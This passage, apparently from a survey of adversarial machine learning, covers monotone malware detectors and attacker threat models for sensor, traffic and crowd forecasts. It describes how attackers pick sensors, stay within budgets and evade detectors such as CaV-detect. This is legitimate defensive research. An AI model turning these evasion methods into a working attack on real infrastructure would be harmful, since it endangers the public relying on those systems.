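| Incer and colleagues, malware detected at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |

The "13%" fall in detection rate that later papers often repeat comes from the last row. It is a fall of 13 percentage points, or 17% of the original rate. It reflects both the monotonicity constraint and a smaller set of features. Incer and colleagues dropped features that attackers can easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept only 8 of 13 categories. The ordinary detector used all 13, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss comes from each change.

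A defender can use both kinds of model together. Incer and colleagues combined them and raised an alarm if either one did. With the thresholds adjusted to keep false alarms near 1%, the pair caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector in the pair caught 56%, and an attacker could not hide those programs by adding content. Microsoft took a similar approach with its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It runs both kinds because its monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones. It reported that one monotone model blocked malware that nothing else blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

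### Every robust detector has a monotone form

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if no change available to an attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. They prove that a monotone classifier is robust if the attacker can only raise feature values. Conversely, they prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a monotone classifier.

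The converse has a simple proof. If the attacker cannot lower a detector's score, that score can serve as the new feature, and a final stage that passes it on unchanged is monotone. If the attacker can lower the score but cannot turn a positive verdict negative, the verdict, coded as 0 or 1, can serve as the feature instead. So if a good robust detector exists, it has a monotone version that is just as accurate, though the theorem does not provide a way to find the right features.

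Their experiments show how much robustness depends on those features. A standard feature set for Windows programs includes histograms, which record what share of a file each byte value makes up. An attacker can lower one value's share by adding bytes with other values. With these features, a monotone network withstood all eight attacks on only 71.5% of the malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. With 40 features that the researchers chose because attackers can hardly reduce them, both networks withstood every attack on every sample. Most of the robustness here came from the choice of features, and the monotone network was much less accurate.

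Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network to find suitable features from examples of attacks. For example, if an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent, one count falls and another rises, but their sum stays the same, so the network can safely use the sum. This network withstood the attacks on 96.0% of samples and separated malware from harmless programs slightly better than the ordinary network. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of change in its training examples.

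### MalSets

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) describes MalSets, an Android malware detector that tries to reduce the drawbacks of constraints by applying them to as little of the model as possible. MalSets treats each app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A language model turns each string into a list of numbers, an unconstrained network scores each list, max-pooling combines the scores, and a linear final stage with non-negative weights produces the result. Older detectors recognise only a fixed list of strings from their training data, while MalSets can also process strings that first appear after training.

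Herzog and colleagues trained their models on apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table gives each design's F1 score and the success rate of an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

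| Design | F1 without an attack | Detected malware that the attacker could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, which sums evidence | 37.5 | 100% |
| Same, with a non-negative output layer only | 17.5 | 100% |
| Same, with all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0% |
| Max-pooling with an ordinary final stage | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets: max-pooling with a monotone final stage | 38.4 | 0% |

The network in the second row lost over half its F1 score and gained no protection. Its earlier layers could still cancel evidence before it reached the output. The fourth row confirms that max-pooling is not enough to protect a model without a monotone final stage. Four other attacks, including two that only query the detector, also failed against MalSets every time.

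The monotone constraint still lowered MalSets' F1 score by 20.2% compared with its unconstrained version, although MalSets scored slightly higher than the older ordinary network. The three older types of monotone detector in the study lost more, between 22.8% and 64.9%. MalSets scored higher than its unconstrained version when the attacker modified every malicious app and the detectors learned from the modified apps. It stayed at 38.4, while the unconstrained version fell to between 30.3 and 36.7, depending on the strength of the attack.

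### A crowd warning

The same trade-off would appear in a forecast from phone counts. Suppose a city issues a warning when it expects at least 3,000 people at a station in half an hour. An ordinary forecaster uses the number of phones at the station (a), in the surrounding streets (b), and at a concert hall across town (c), whose visitors are unlikely to come to the station:

f = 0.6a + 0.5b − 0.4c

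One evening the counts are 4,000, 3,000 and 1,000. The forecast is 2,400 + 1,500 − 400 = 3,500, so the city issues a warning. An attacker who takes 1,500 extra phones to the concert hall lowers the forecast to 2,900 and prevents the warning.

A monotone forecaster cannot use a negative weight for the concert hall. Suppose it subtracts a constant 600 instead, which is the effect of a typical 1,500 phones there:

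g = 0.6a + 0.5b − 600

The forecast is now 3,300. Extra phones at the concert hall have no effect, and extra phones anywhere else raise the forecast, so the attacker cannot prevent the warning.

On concert nights, the monotone model can cause a false warning without any attacker. With counts of 3,500, 3,200 and 4,000, the ordinary model correctly forecasts 2,100 people, but the monotone one forecasts 3,100. The constraint also doesn't prevent deliberate false warnings. On an evening with counts of 3,000, 2,400 and 1,500, both models forecast 2,400, and 1,000 extra phones at the station raise both forecasts to 3,000.

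### False alarms and reversed alarms

For sensors, false alarms may be the more serious problem. Malware writers have no reason to make harmless programs look malicious, but someone might well want to close a station or stop a production line. A monotone model makes false alarms simpler to cause, since the attacker can raise every reachable reading to its cap.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a study of predictive maintenance, suggests that false alarms can also be the easier attack. Its signed attacks on engine sensor data could typically lower the predicted remaining life by 67.0 operating cycles, making a healthy engine look worn, but could raise it by only 8.8. The study did not test monotone models or attackers limited to adding signal. If other systems have the same imbalance, though, monotonicity would protect against the attack that was already harder.

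Some alarms respond to a falling signal. One type of smoke detector shines a beam across a room and raises the alarm when smoke reduces the light that arrives. An attacker with a lamp can replace the lost light and hide the smoke. Recoding the reading as "missing light" would not help, because the attacker could then lower it by adding light. The guarantee still applies in reverse, so added light cannot cause a false alarm.

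The guarantee also requires a single score and a fixed threshold. A classifier that chooses between "pedestrian" and "empty road" compares two scores, and added signal could raise both but raise "empty road" more. Fleshman and colleagues encountered this problem with images, where an attacker can get a cat classified as a potato by adding potato features without removing any cat features. They found that non-negative weights had some benefit for images, but acknowledged that stronger attacks such as PGD defeat the method.

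Laser scanners provide a partial test of the design behind MalSets. PointNet, a widely used network for recognising objects in laser scans, also uses max-pooling, as *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) explains. In its basic form it processes each point separately, so added points cannot lower the pooled values. *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that added points, clusters or whole objects can still fool it. This fits the MalSets results, because PointNet's final stage is not monotone and has to choose among many classes. It does not show that a monotone final stage would have protected a scanner. Some laser attacks also remove points, which would break the guarantee even with a monotone final stage.

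### Baselines, shares and traffic jams

Preprocessing can undo the guarantee in a sensor system, as padding did in MalConv. Adding phones in one district lowers every other district's share of the total. If the city's warning depended on the station's share, extra phones at the concert hall could cancel the warning.

Models that compare current readings with past ones have the same weakness. Suppose an alarm goes off when a count reaches twice the average of the previous four weeks. If the average is 2,000, a crowd of 4,200 sets it off. An attacker who adds 150 phones throughout those four weeks raises the average to 2,150 and the threshold to 4,300, so the same crowd no longer sets off the alarm. A designer who wants the guarantee has to check the whole calculation from raw readings to alarm, including any readings from earlier weeks.

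Some real relationships are not monotone. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026) uses a traffic model in which speed falls from its maximum on an empty road to zero on a full one. The number of vehicles that pass a sensor each hour is density times speed, so it first rises with density and then falls. For example, if speed falls linearly from 100 km/h on an empty road to zero at 120 vehicles per kilometre, about 1,670 vehicles pass each hour both at a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre, when traffic is light, and at a density of 100, when it is almost at a standstill. A monotone model whose only input is this count cannot flag the jam without also flagging the light traffic. Density would be a better input, because congestion rises with it.

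Where the true relation is monotone, the constraint may reduce accuracy only slightly or even improve it. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) found that encouraging monotonicity reduced errors in forecasts of systems known to be monotone. However, the study used a training penalty, and its networks still violated monotonicity occasionally, so they were more accurate but not guaranteed to be monotone. The heavy losses in malware detection came largely from discarding useful evidence of harmlessness, so a sensor system with little such evidence would lose less.

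## Threat models that count devices, access and time

A monotone model's guarantee holds however many devices an attacker uses. For other models, it matters how many devices the attacker has, which places the attacker can enter and how long the devices can stay there. The budgets ε and B leave out most of these limits because they treat every reading as reachable and every unit of change as equally difficult. Each physical limit adds its own constraint on δ. The worked examples below are illustrations, not published results, and several reuse the linear forecaster with weights w = (3, −2, 1, −4) and ε = 0.1.

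### Reaching sensors and paying for devices

Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker has access to sensor i and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can only add signal and can reach at most K sensors has to satisfy

0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε · zᵢ, with Σ zᵢ ≤ K

If the model is linear, the attacker picks the K readings with the largest weights of the right sign. With K = 1, the non-negative attacker can raise the example forecast by 0.3 or lower it by 0.4, and a signed attacker can move it by 0.4 either way. Sometimes the attacker has no choice of readings. Saleh and colleagues simulated an attacker at a traffic signal who could reach only one approach, so every zᵢ was fixed in advance.

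Some sensors are harder to reach than others. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, give each sensor its own price bᵢ and replace the count with

Σ bᵢ zᵢ ≤ C

where C is the most the attacker can spend. They expect urban roads to have newer, better-secured equipment than rural ones, so an urban sensor costs more to attack but also affects the forecasts more.

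Once at a sensor, the attacker has to pay for the change itself. If raising reading i by one unit costs cᵢ, the limit is

Σ cᵢ δᵢ ≤ C

and the attacker should rank readings by wᵢ/cᵢ, not by wᵢ. If the first reading in the example costs four times as much to raise as the third, the third becomes the better target, even though its weight is only a third as large. The device budgets that Ali and colleagues used for crowd forecasts are the special case in which every cᵢ is the same.

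The number of devices an attacker needs can also depend on the signal already present. Suppose a navigation service estimates a road's speed by averaging the speeds of the phones on it. If ten drivers are travelling at 60 km/h, an attacker needs 27 phones moving at 5 km/h to bring the average down to 20 km/h. With a hundred drivers, the attacker needs 267 phones to do the same.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, allow different prices for raising and lowering a value:

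cost = Σ ( cᵢ⁺ · max(δᵢ, 0) + cᵢ⁻ · max(−δᵢ, 0) )

For an attacker who can only add signal, every cᵢ⁻ is infinite. If cᵢ⁻ is high but finite, the attacker could, with effort, remove signal, for example by persuading people to switch off their phones.

A battery-powered lamp or heater is limited by the energy in its battery. If it draws power Pₜ during each interval of length Δt, the total energy it uses cannot exceed the battery's capacity E, so Σ Pₜ Δt ≤ E. A 20 watt-hour battery can run a 10-watt lamp for two hours, or for four if the lamp is on half the time.

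The attacker must also use a whole number of devices, so δᵢ = u · nᵢ, where u is the effect of one device and nᵢ is 0, 1, 2 and so on. This hardly matters for phones, because u is 0.001 in the crowd model and rounding down to a whole phone reduces the attack's effect by less than 0.004 even at a weight of 4. It matters more when each device has a large effect and the attacker needs an exact reading. If one heater raises a thermometer by 2 °C, the attacker cannot make it read exactly 3 °C too high with any number of these heaters.

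### Shared emitters, fixed patterns and missing information

One emitter often changes many readings at once. If emitter j has output sⱼ ≥ 0 and raises reading i by Aᵢⱼ per unit of output, then

δ = A s

and each unit from emitter j changes a linear forecast by Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢⱼ. A lamp that lights all four sensors in the example equally is worth 3 − 2 + 1 − 4 = −2 per unit, so it cannot raise the forecast at all. The ban on subtraction alone had reduced the largest possible rise from 1.0 to 0.4. Sharing one lamp removes the rest. A beam that reached only the first and third sensors would restore it.

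Moving or switching devices costs money too. An attacker who leaves them in place has to use the same pattern at every time step:

δᵢ,ₜ = pᵢ ≥ 0 for every t

If each change costs m per unit instead of being impossible, the constraint becomes m · Σ |δᵢ,ₜ − δᵢ,ₜ₋₁| ≤ C.

Suppose a forecaster gives a station's latest count a weight of 4 and the count before it a weight of −3, because rising counts tend to keep rising. An attacker who uses phones to add 0.1 to the count and leaves them in place raises the next forecast by 0.4, but every later one by only 0.1. If the attacker removes the phones after one interval, the first forecast rises by 0.4 and the second falls by 0.3, since the inflated count is now the earlier of the two. An analyst who computes the attack's effect on only one forecast will miss these changes from one forecast to the next.

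The attacker may also have to choose the pattern before seeing the input. A universal perturbation is one fixed δ meant to work on many inputs, and the attacker can look for it by maximising the average effect over N past inputs:

(1/N) Σ [ F(xₙ + δ) − F(xₙ) ]

Having to choose δ before seeing the input does not weaken an attack on a linear model as long as no reading hits its ceiling, because the best δ is the same for every input. It can weaken attacks on other models. Suppose one device raises the forecast by 4 at a stadium on match days and by 0 there on other days, but by 3 at a market every day. If half of all days are match days, an attacker who knows which kind of day it is can move the device and raise the forecast by 3.5 on average, while one who has to commit in advance does best at the market and raises it by 3.

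*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for attacking systems such as power grids when the attacker can read the sensors they control but no others. The attacker takes plausible values for the unseen sensors from historical data and searches for one perturbation that works with most of those values. The search has to finish before the next reading is due, so the number of steps times the time per step must be less than the sampling interval. On a simulated power grid, the search took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds, while the control systems of real grids typically sample every two to four seconds.

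### Hard limits and cost terms

All of these constraints are hard limits: the attacker gets the largest possible gain G without exceeding C. The alternative is to subtract the cost from the gain,

maximise G − λ · cost

where λ is the gain the attacker demands for each unit of cost. Under a hard limit, an attacker spends anything that helps, up to C. With a cost term, the attacker stops when the next device is no longer worth its price.

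Kireev and colleagues argue that a threat model for fraud detection should weigh the attacker's costs against the gain from each target, since getting a $2,000 transaction past the detector justifies more expense than getting a $200 one past it. If the gain g from a target is fixed, an attacker who requires a profit of at least τ can spend at most g − τ, so each target has its own spending limit. They found that defences which treat all attacks as equally valuable can make a system less robust against attackers who take value into account.

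The two views can lead to different attacks. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a crowd forecast and has four possible sites. Each site takes a certain number of hours to set up and has no effect until it is finished. The effects of finished sites add up.

| Site | Rise in forecast (people) | Hours of work | Rise per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 95 | 5 | 19 |
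| D | 110 | 8 | 13.75 |

An attacker with ten hours does best by choosing sites B and C, for a rise of 195. Two simple rules give smaller rises. Taking the largest effect first leads to D and then A, for 140. Taking the best rise per hour first leads to A and B, for 130, and the four hours left are not enough for either remaining site.

The cost term never selects just B and C either. It selects every site whose rise per hour exceeds λ, so it cannot select C without A. At λ = 19.5 it selects A and B, and at λ = 15 it selects A, B and C, which takes eleven hours. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) calls such missing solutions gaps and notes that there are none if returns diminish strictly, which here would mean that each further device at a site adds less than the one before.

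Any solution found with the cost term is a true optimum, which is why *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes the method as "fail-safe". A and B, for example, are the best use of six hours. But a researcher who tests a system with a cost term and reports 130 as the most an attacker can achieve in ten hours has understated the attack by a third.

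### Choosing sensors on a road network

The same problem arises in traffic forecasting. Many forecasting models treat a road network as a graph in which each sensor is a node linked to nearby sensors, and the forecast for each sensor draws on its neighbours' readings. An attack on one sensor therefore affects forecasts for others, but only within a few links, so Zhu and colleagues expected the best sites to attack to be scattered across the city.

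Their algorithm estimates each sensor's effect by querying the model, then picks the sensors with the largest effect per unit of budget first, like the second rule above. They tested it on speed data from Los Angeles and Hong Kong, with a budget of 50 units and each sensor using one unit per neighbour. Against one forecaster in Los Angeles, the algorithm changed predictions by 5.46 km/h on average. Ignoring how much budget each sensor used reduced this to 3.18 km/h, and choosing at random reduced it to 1.06. Choosing the best-connected sensors did worse than choosing at random, at 0.74. Those sensors used the most budget, so the attacker could choose only a few.

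Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, got nearly the opposite result for well-connected sensors. The attacker can control any five sensors and wants to distort the forecast for one stretch of road. Zhang compared four ways of choosing the five, including "degree", which takes the sensors with the most neighbours, "saliency", which takes the sensors a surrogate model is most sensitive to, and "corridor", which takes sensors along a connected stretch of road. The table gives the resulting forecast error in miles per hour for Graph WaveNet and STGCN.

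| Forecaster and region | Degree | Saliency | Corridor | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, Los Angeles | 9.7 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Graph WaveNet, Bay Area | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| STGCN, Los Angeles | 40.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| STGCN, Bay Area | 13.4 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Degree did best in three of the four settings, and it requires only a public map. Saliency, which Zhang introduces as the strongest choice for a few sensors, lost to random selection in three. Four settings are too few for a firm ranking, but nothing in them suggests that keeping the model secret would protect it. The contrast with Zhu and colleagues comes at least partly from how much of the attacker's budget each sensor uses. Well-connected sensors are attractive targets when every sensor uses the same amount, but poor ones when connections raise that amount, so this assumption can decide which sensors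 look critical.

### Why a small norm may not mean stealth

Most earlier studies of traffic forecasting limited each change to ε and measured the average error over the whole network. Zhang objects to both choices. An attacker with a practical aim, such as diverting traffic from one road, can succeed while barely changing the network-wide average error. The cap ε comes from image research, but a compromised traffic sensor can report any speed within its range. A large change that resembles an ordinary traffic jam may also look less suspicious than a small one that contradicts the neighbouring sensors.

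Zhang's main attack therefore has no ε. Its objective rewards pushing the forecast towards a jam and subtracts penalties for the total size of the change, disagreement with neighbouring sensors, and abrupt changes over time. These penalties are a cost term in the sense above, although they represent suspicion rather than money. In one simulated case from the Bay Area, the attack lowered the reported speeds on a stretch of freeway from 68.7 to 58.6 mph. The forecast fell to 31 mph, although the true speed was 68.1 mph.

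On the Bay Area data, this attack raised Graph WaveNet's error on the target road to 41.1 mph, compared with 6.1 mph for an attack limited by ε. Training the model on ε-limited attacks only reduced the error to 39.7 mph. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitating a jam, because the stronger attack could also make larger changes and controlled the sensors next to the target road. Controlling those sensors meant the attacker needed access to more than five sensors.

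The attack was also less stealthy than the argument implies. Because it imitated congestion, it did not show up in network-wide averages, and models trained on other attacks missed it. But Zhang built a detector specifically for it, which compares each sensor with its neighbours and its own recent past. The detector flagged 62 to 100 per cent of the attacks and none of the slowest quarter of normal traffic. Even an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it raised the error of one defended forecaster only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Zhang acknowledges that a genuine but unusual event could still trigger the detector.

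Both traffic studies let the attacker falsify readings in either direction. An attacker who could only raise speed readings could hide a jam but would struggle to fake one, because faking a jam means lowering the reported speed. An attacker who adds slow phones to a road can fake a jam, because the phones lower the average speed. If the model receives travel times instead of speeds, the same phones raise its input. Whether this attack counts as non-negative therefore depends on the unit the designer chose, and a designer who wants the guarantee of a monotone model should choose the unit first.

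### Sensors that check one another

Other researchers write consistency into the problem as a hard limit. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a plant in which a model predicts each important sensor's reading from the others and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold τₛ. The attacker knows the whole system, can falsify at most K sensors (the paper calls this number B), and wants to push one critical reading as far as possible without an alarm:

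|ỹₛ − fₛ(ỹ₋ₛ)| ≤ τₛ for every sensor s with a detector

Here ỹₛ is the reported value and fₛ(ỹ₋ₛ) is the prediction from all the other reported values. Falsifying one sensor can make an unaltered one look wrong, so the attacker has to choose which sensors to falsify and their values together.

Ghafouri and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For linear detectors, they use a standard optimiser with an on/off variable for each sensor, like zᵢ above. For neural networks, they repeatedly solve a linear approximation. In a simulated chemical plant, the neural networks predicted readings more accurately than the linear models, but the attacker could often push their predictions further without raising an alarm. Lowering the thresholds for the most exposed sensors and raising them for the least exposed reduced the damage without adding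 false alarms.

The paper's attacker can shift readings both ways, but the paper concentrates on lowering them. It gives the example of a false low temperature that makes a controller overheat a reactor. An attacker who can only raise readings cannot do that, though false high readings could still cause needless cooling. Upward attacks are also harder for this attacker. Suppose a detector predicts a temperature as 0.6a − 0.4b and raises an alarm when the reading differs from the prediction by more than 2 degrees. The original readings match the prediction exactly, and the attacker can change any reading by up to 10. An attacker who can shift readings both ways raises a by 10 and lowers b by 10, which raises the prediction by 10, so the temperature reading can also rise by 10. An attacker who can only raise readings cannot lower b, so the prediction rises by at most 6 and the temperature reading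 by at most 8.

ConAML replaces learned detectors with physical laws. If one meter measures the current entering a junction and two others measure the currents leaving it, the first reading must equal the sum of the other two. For linear laws of this kind, the perturbation has to satisfy

Φ δ = 0

where each row of the matrix Φ holds the coefficients of one law. Li and colleagues state that in practice their attacker can always find a perturbation that satisfies these equations. For an attacker who can only add, this depends on the signs. At the junction it is still possible, for example by adding 2 to the first meter and 1 to each of the others. But if three readings must always add up to the same total, any increase requires a decrease elsewhere, and the only permitted perturbation is zero.

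Despite the constraints, most of the attackers' false data went undetected in both of the study's simulated systems. On the power grid, attackers controlled 10, 13 or 15 of 46 measurements and knew neither the model nor the other readings. They reduced the share of false data that the detector caught to 14.4, 4.3 and 28.1 per cent, respectively. On data from a water-treatment test plant, the share fell below 3 per cent.

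Li and colleagues suggest that controlling more sensors did not always help the attacker because each additional sensor adds constraints. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an attacker with a perfect search could leave the additional sensors' readings unchanged. Their search is not exhaustive, and they generated separate test data for each number of sensors.

### Whether the risk of detection can replace a budget

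Researchers disagree about whether a threat model needs an explicit budget. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes one. The attacker misleads drivers by changing the travel time that a navigation app shows for each road e by an amount aₑ, and the changes at each time step must stay within a budget B, so that Σ |aₑ| ≤ B.

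Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, dropped this limit as "superfluous". They argue that larger changes are easier to detect, so a rational attacker will keep changes small anyway. Their attacker can only add, since every aₑ must be zero or greater. A defender watches the travel times and decides at each step whether to raise an alert. A correct alert ends the attack, and a false one brings the defender a fixed penalty. Eghtesad and colleagues trained attackers and defenders against each other in simulation. On a network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 76 road segments, the resulting defender held the increase in total travel time to 38 per cent against the strongest attacker they found.

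A simple example shows when the argument works. Suppose adding a minutes to a road's travel time gains the attacker a units, but the defender catches the attack with probability a/10 and reduces the gain to zero. The expected gain is a(1 − a/10), which is largest at a = 5. An attacker who can add up to 8 minutes will still choose 5, so the budget makes no difference. An attacker limited to 3 minutes will choose 3, and a model without a budget overestimates the threat. Subtracting 0.4 units from the expected gain for each added minute has a similar effect, lowering the best choice from 5 to 3.

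The argument also depends on a working detector and a fast response. When Eghtesad and colleagues removed the defender from their model, only the fixed length of the simulation limited the total delay the attacker could cause. With the defender in place, a correct alert stops the false data immediately. If a city took ten minutes to respond, an attacker who needed only a brief diversion would have little reason to hold back.

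An attack's risk of detection also doesn't indicate how many devices it requires. As the phone example showed, the same false slowdown can take ten times as many phones on a busy road as on a quiet one, but the 2026 model doesn't penalize the attacker for the phones used in either case.

An analyst can combine a hard budget for what the attacker owns with a cost term for what might deter them. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from being caught. They add that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers whose costs are higher.

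## Simulated attacks with extra devices on crowd forecasts

Crowd forecasts are convenient for testing a strict limit on the number of devices an attacker can add, because their inputs are already device counts. Ali and colleagues gave a simulated attacker up to 15,000 devices and concluded that changing a forecast in the physical world would take an impractically large number of them. In the June 2024 journal version, they still call such an attack "extremely challenging". They deployed no devices, so their conclusion depends on how they converted devices into counts and what they assumed the attacker wants.

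### The data and the models

The TaxiBJ data come from the GPS records of Beijing taxis. *Deep Spatio-Temporal Residual Networks for Citywide Crowd Flows Prediction* (Zhang, Zheng and Qi, 2016) defines a cell's inflow as the number of times a recorded position moves into the cell from outside during a half-hour interval, and its outflow as the number of moves out. The maps therefore count border crossings, so a taxi that crosses ten borders adds ten to the inflows and ten to the outflows, and one that stays in its cell adds nothing. Phone signals could supply the same measure for pedestrians, and Ali and colleagues treat each device as roughly one person.

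The simulated attacks targeted three kinds of model. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network with no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. ST-ResNet, designed by Zhang and colleagues, treats each map like an image and combines every cell with those around it. T-GCN treats the cells as nodes in a graph, passes information between connected nodes, and tracks how the counts change over time. In the main tests, each model forecast the next map from the latest map and five earlier ones. Together, these six maps cover three hours and contain 12,288 numbers.

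The original ST-ResNet also uses maps from previous days and weeks, along with weather and holidays. Ali and colleagues left these out so that all three models had the same input. Leaving out the older maps probably helps the attacker, who would otherwise have to bring devices to the city days in advance to influence every map.

In both the digital and the physical attacks, the attacker knows the model's weights, can read its input and wants the model to forecast one particular map of the whole city.

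### Consistency and validity

Ali and colleagues also built a detector, CaV-detect, which checks each input for consistency and validity before the model uses it.

The consistency check compares the maps that successive inputs share. A forecast made at 18:00 uses the maps from 15:30 to 18:00, and one made at 18:30 uses those from 16:00 to 18:30. The five maps common to both should be identical. A standard attack computes a new perturbation for every forecast, so it might add 40 devices to a cell in the 18:00 map and then, half an hour later, remove 20 from the same cell in the same map. CaV-detect stores earlier inputs and rejects any new input whose shared maps differ from the stored ones.

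The validity check works because devices entering a cell must have come from nearby. A cell's inflow cannot exceed the total outflow of the 24 cells around it in a 5 × 5 block, and its outflow cannot exceed their total inflow. For example, suppose a city has only three cells in a row, A, B and C, and in half an hour 30 devices move from A to B, 40 from A to C, 20 from C to B and 10 from B to A. B's inflow is 50, which is within the limit of 90 set by the total outflow of A and C.

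| Cell | Inflow | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 20 |

B's inflow of 50 is valid because 90 devices left A and C. If an attacker adds 60 devices, the inflow becomes 110 and at least 20 devices have no possible origin. But an attacker who adds 30 passes the check, even though none of those 30 devices left another cell. A real map can allow much larger additions. If each of the 25 cells in a block has an inflow and outflow of 100, the central cell's inflow could rise to 2,400 without violating the rule.

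The paper's formula is looser still, because it adds the inflow and outflow results before testing whether the sum is positive. B's inflow of 110 is 20 too high, but its outflow of 10 is 40 below the limit of 50. The sum is −20, so the invalid input passes. Testing the two results separately would fix this.

A stricter check would compare total inflow with total outflow across the whole map. Every move between two cells adds one to each total, so the two should match, except for vehicles that cross the map's outer edge. In the example both totals are 100, and adding 30 to B's inflow alone would raise total inflow to 130 and leave total outflow at 100. Ali and colleagues did not test this check.

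### The CVPR attack

An attacker who knows about CaV-detect could modify the usual attack by adding a penalty for failing CaV-detect's checks. Ali and colleagues tried this and found that the attacker could no longer change the forecast noticeably. They then designed CVPR ("consistent, valid and physically realizable"), an attack that builds these requirements into the perturbation.

For consistency, CVPR adds the same pattern, called a universal perturbation, to all six maps, so each map keeps the same changes as it moves back through the history. For validity, the attacker chooses only the added inflows, and the algorithm derives the added outflows from them. Each cell has adjustable weights that divide its added inflow among the surrounding cells. If the attacker adds 30 to B's inflow and the weights are two-thirds for A and one-third for C, the algorithm adds 20 to A's outflow and 10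 to C's.

The search then works like PGD, except that it adjusts both the inflows and the weights and recalculates the outflows after each step. For a physical attack, the projection should set every negative inflow to zero. Most of the digital tests used 500 steps.

The published step size of ε = 0.1 keeps the weights close enough that no neighbouring cell can supply more than about 2.7 times as many devices as any other, however many steps the attack takes. Devices would have to arrive from all 24 surrounding cells, which would be difficult to organise.

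A universal perturbation is also stricter than consistency requires. An attacker could add 50 devices at 18:00 and 20 at 18:30, as long as the 18:00 map still included those 50 later. Repeating one pattern saves the attacker from planning a new one every half hour, but it can require many devices. If 30 of them enter B each half hour and stay there, the attacker needs 180 to alter all six maps. Driving them back would add crossings in the other direction, unless the attacker switched them off for the return trip.

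### What CaV-detect caught

Ali and colleagues compared CVPR with PGD and two simpler attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step along the gradient, and iterative FGSM, which takes many small steps. They also adapted PGD, FGSM and iterative FGSM to the detector by making each perturbation universal and adding a very large penalty for invalid counts.

| Digital attack | Altered inputs that CaV-detect accepted |
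|---|---|
| FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD, standard versions | 0% |
| The same attacks, adapted to the detector | typically about 80–100% |
| CVPR | more than 99.7% |

The detector wrongly rejected at most 0.5% of genuine inputs, or about one every four days if the system forecasts every half hour. The consistency check alone rejected every standard attack, but the validity check missed some, especially at small ε. CaV-detect rejected every adapted FGSM input for T-GCN and ST-ResNet at ε = 0.1, which is a large exception to the figure for adapted attacks.

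Attacks designed to evade the detector, CaV-detect, were less effective than those that ignored it. Among attacks that ignored it, PGD brought forecasts closest to the target and CVPR did worst. Among those designed to evade it, CVPR generally did best. T-GCN was the hardest of the three models to manipulate.

In one test, Ali and colleagues switched off the detector and let PGD set every input to any value from 0 to 1. Even so, none of the models exactly produced either of two target maps, and the MLP returned nearly the same map for both. Some of the attacks' failures therefore come from the models' limited range of outputs, and adding devices would not fix those.

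For the physical tests, Ali and colleagues used budgets of 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 devices, although their description of the settings lists only those up to 10,000. The attacker could query the model at most 20 times. At the smaller budgets, PGD did better than CVPR against all three models, which Ali and colleagues attribute partly to PGD's perturbations being less valid. A real fleet cannot produce an inflow without a matching outflow, so it would not gain that part of PGD's advantage.

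### Converting input units into devices

At ε = 0.1, raising every cell's inflow by the full amount takes 102,400 extra crossings every half hour, or 102,400 devices if each crosses only one border. Spreading 15,000 devices evenly would raise each inflow by only about 15 crossings, or 0.015 in the model's units. The same devices could add the full 0.1 in 150 cells if concentrated there, and 500 devices could do it in five cells.

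But a moving device can cross several borders. The cells are about a kilometre wide, so a car at 30 km/h can cross about 15 borders in half an hour. At that rate, about 6,800 cars could produce the 102,400 crossings, and 15,000 cars could raise every inflow by about 0.22. A person walking at 5 km/h crosses only two or three borders in that time, and would usually have to walk for three hours to affect all six maps. Assuming that each device crosses only one border can therefore overstate the number of vehicles an attacker needs by a factor of 15.

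A car that enters one cell has to leave another, so the attacker cannot raise one cell's inflow alone. Cars that drive in loops raise inflows and outflows together along the whole route. Ali and colleagues did not simulate routes, and nobody has shown how closely a fleet of such cars could match the perturbation an attacker wants.

### Is the number of devices impractical?

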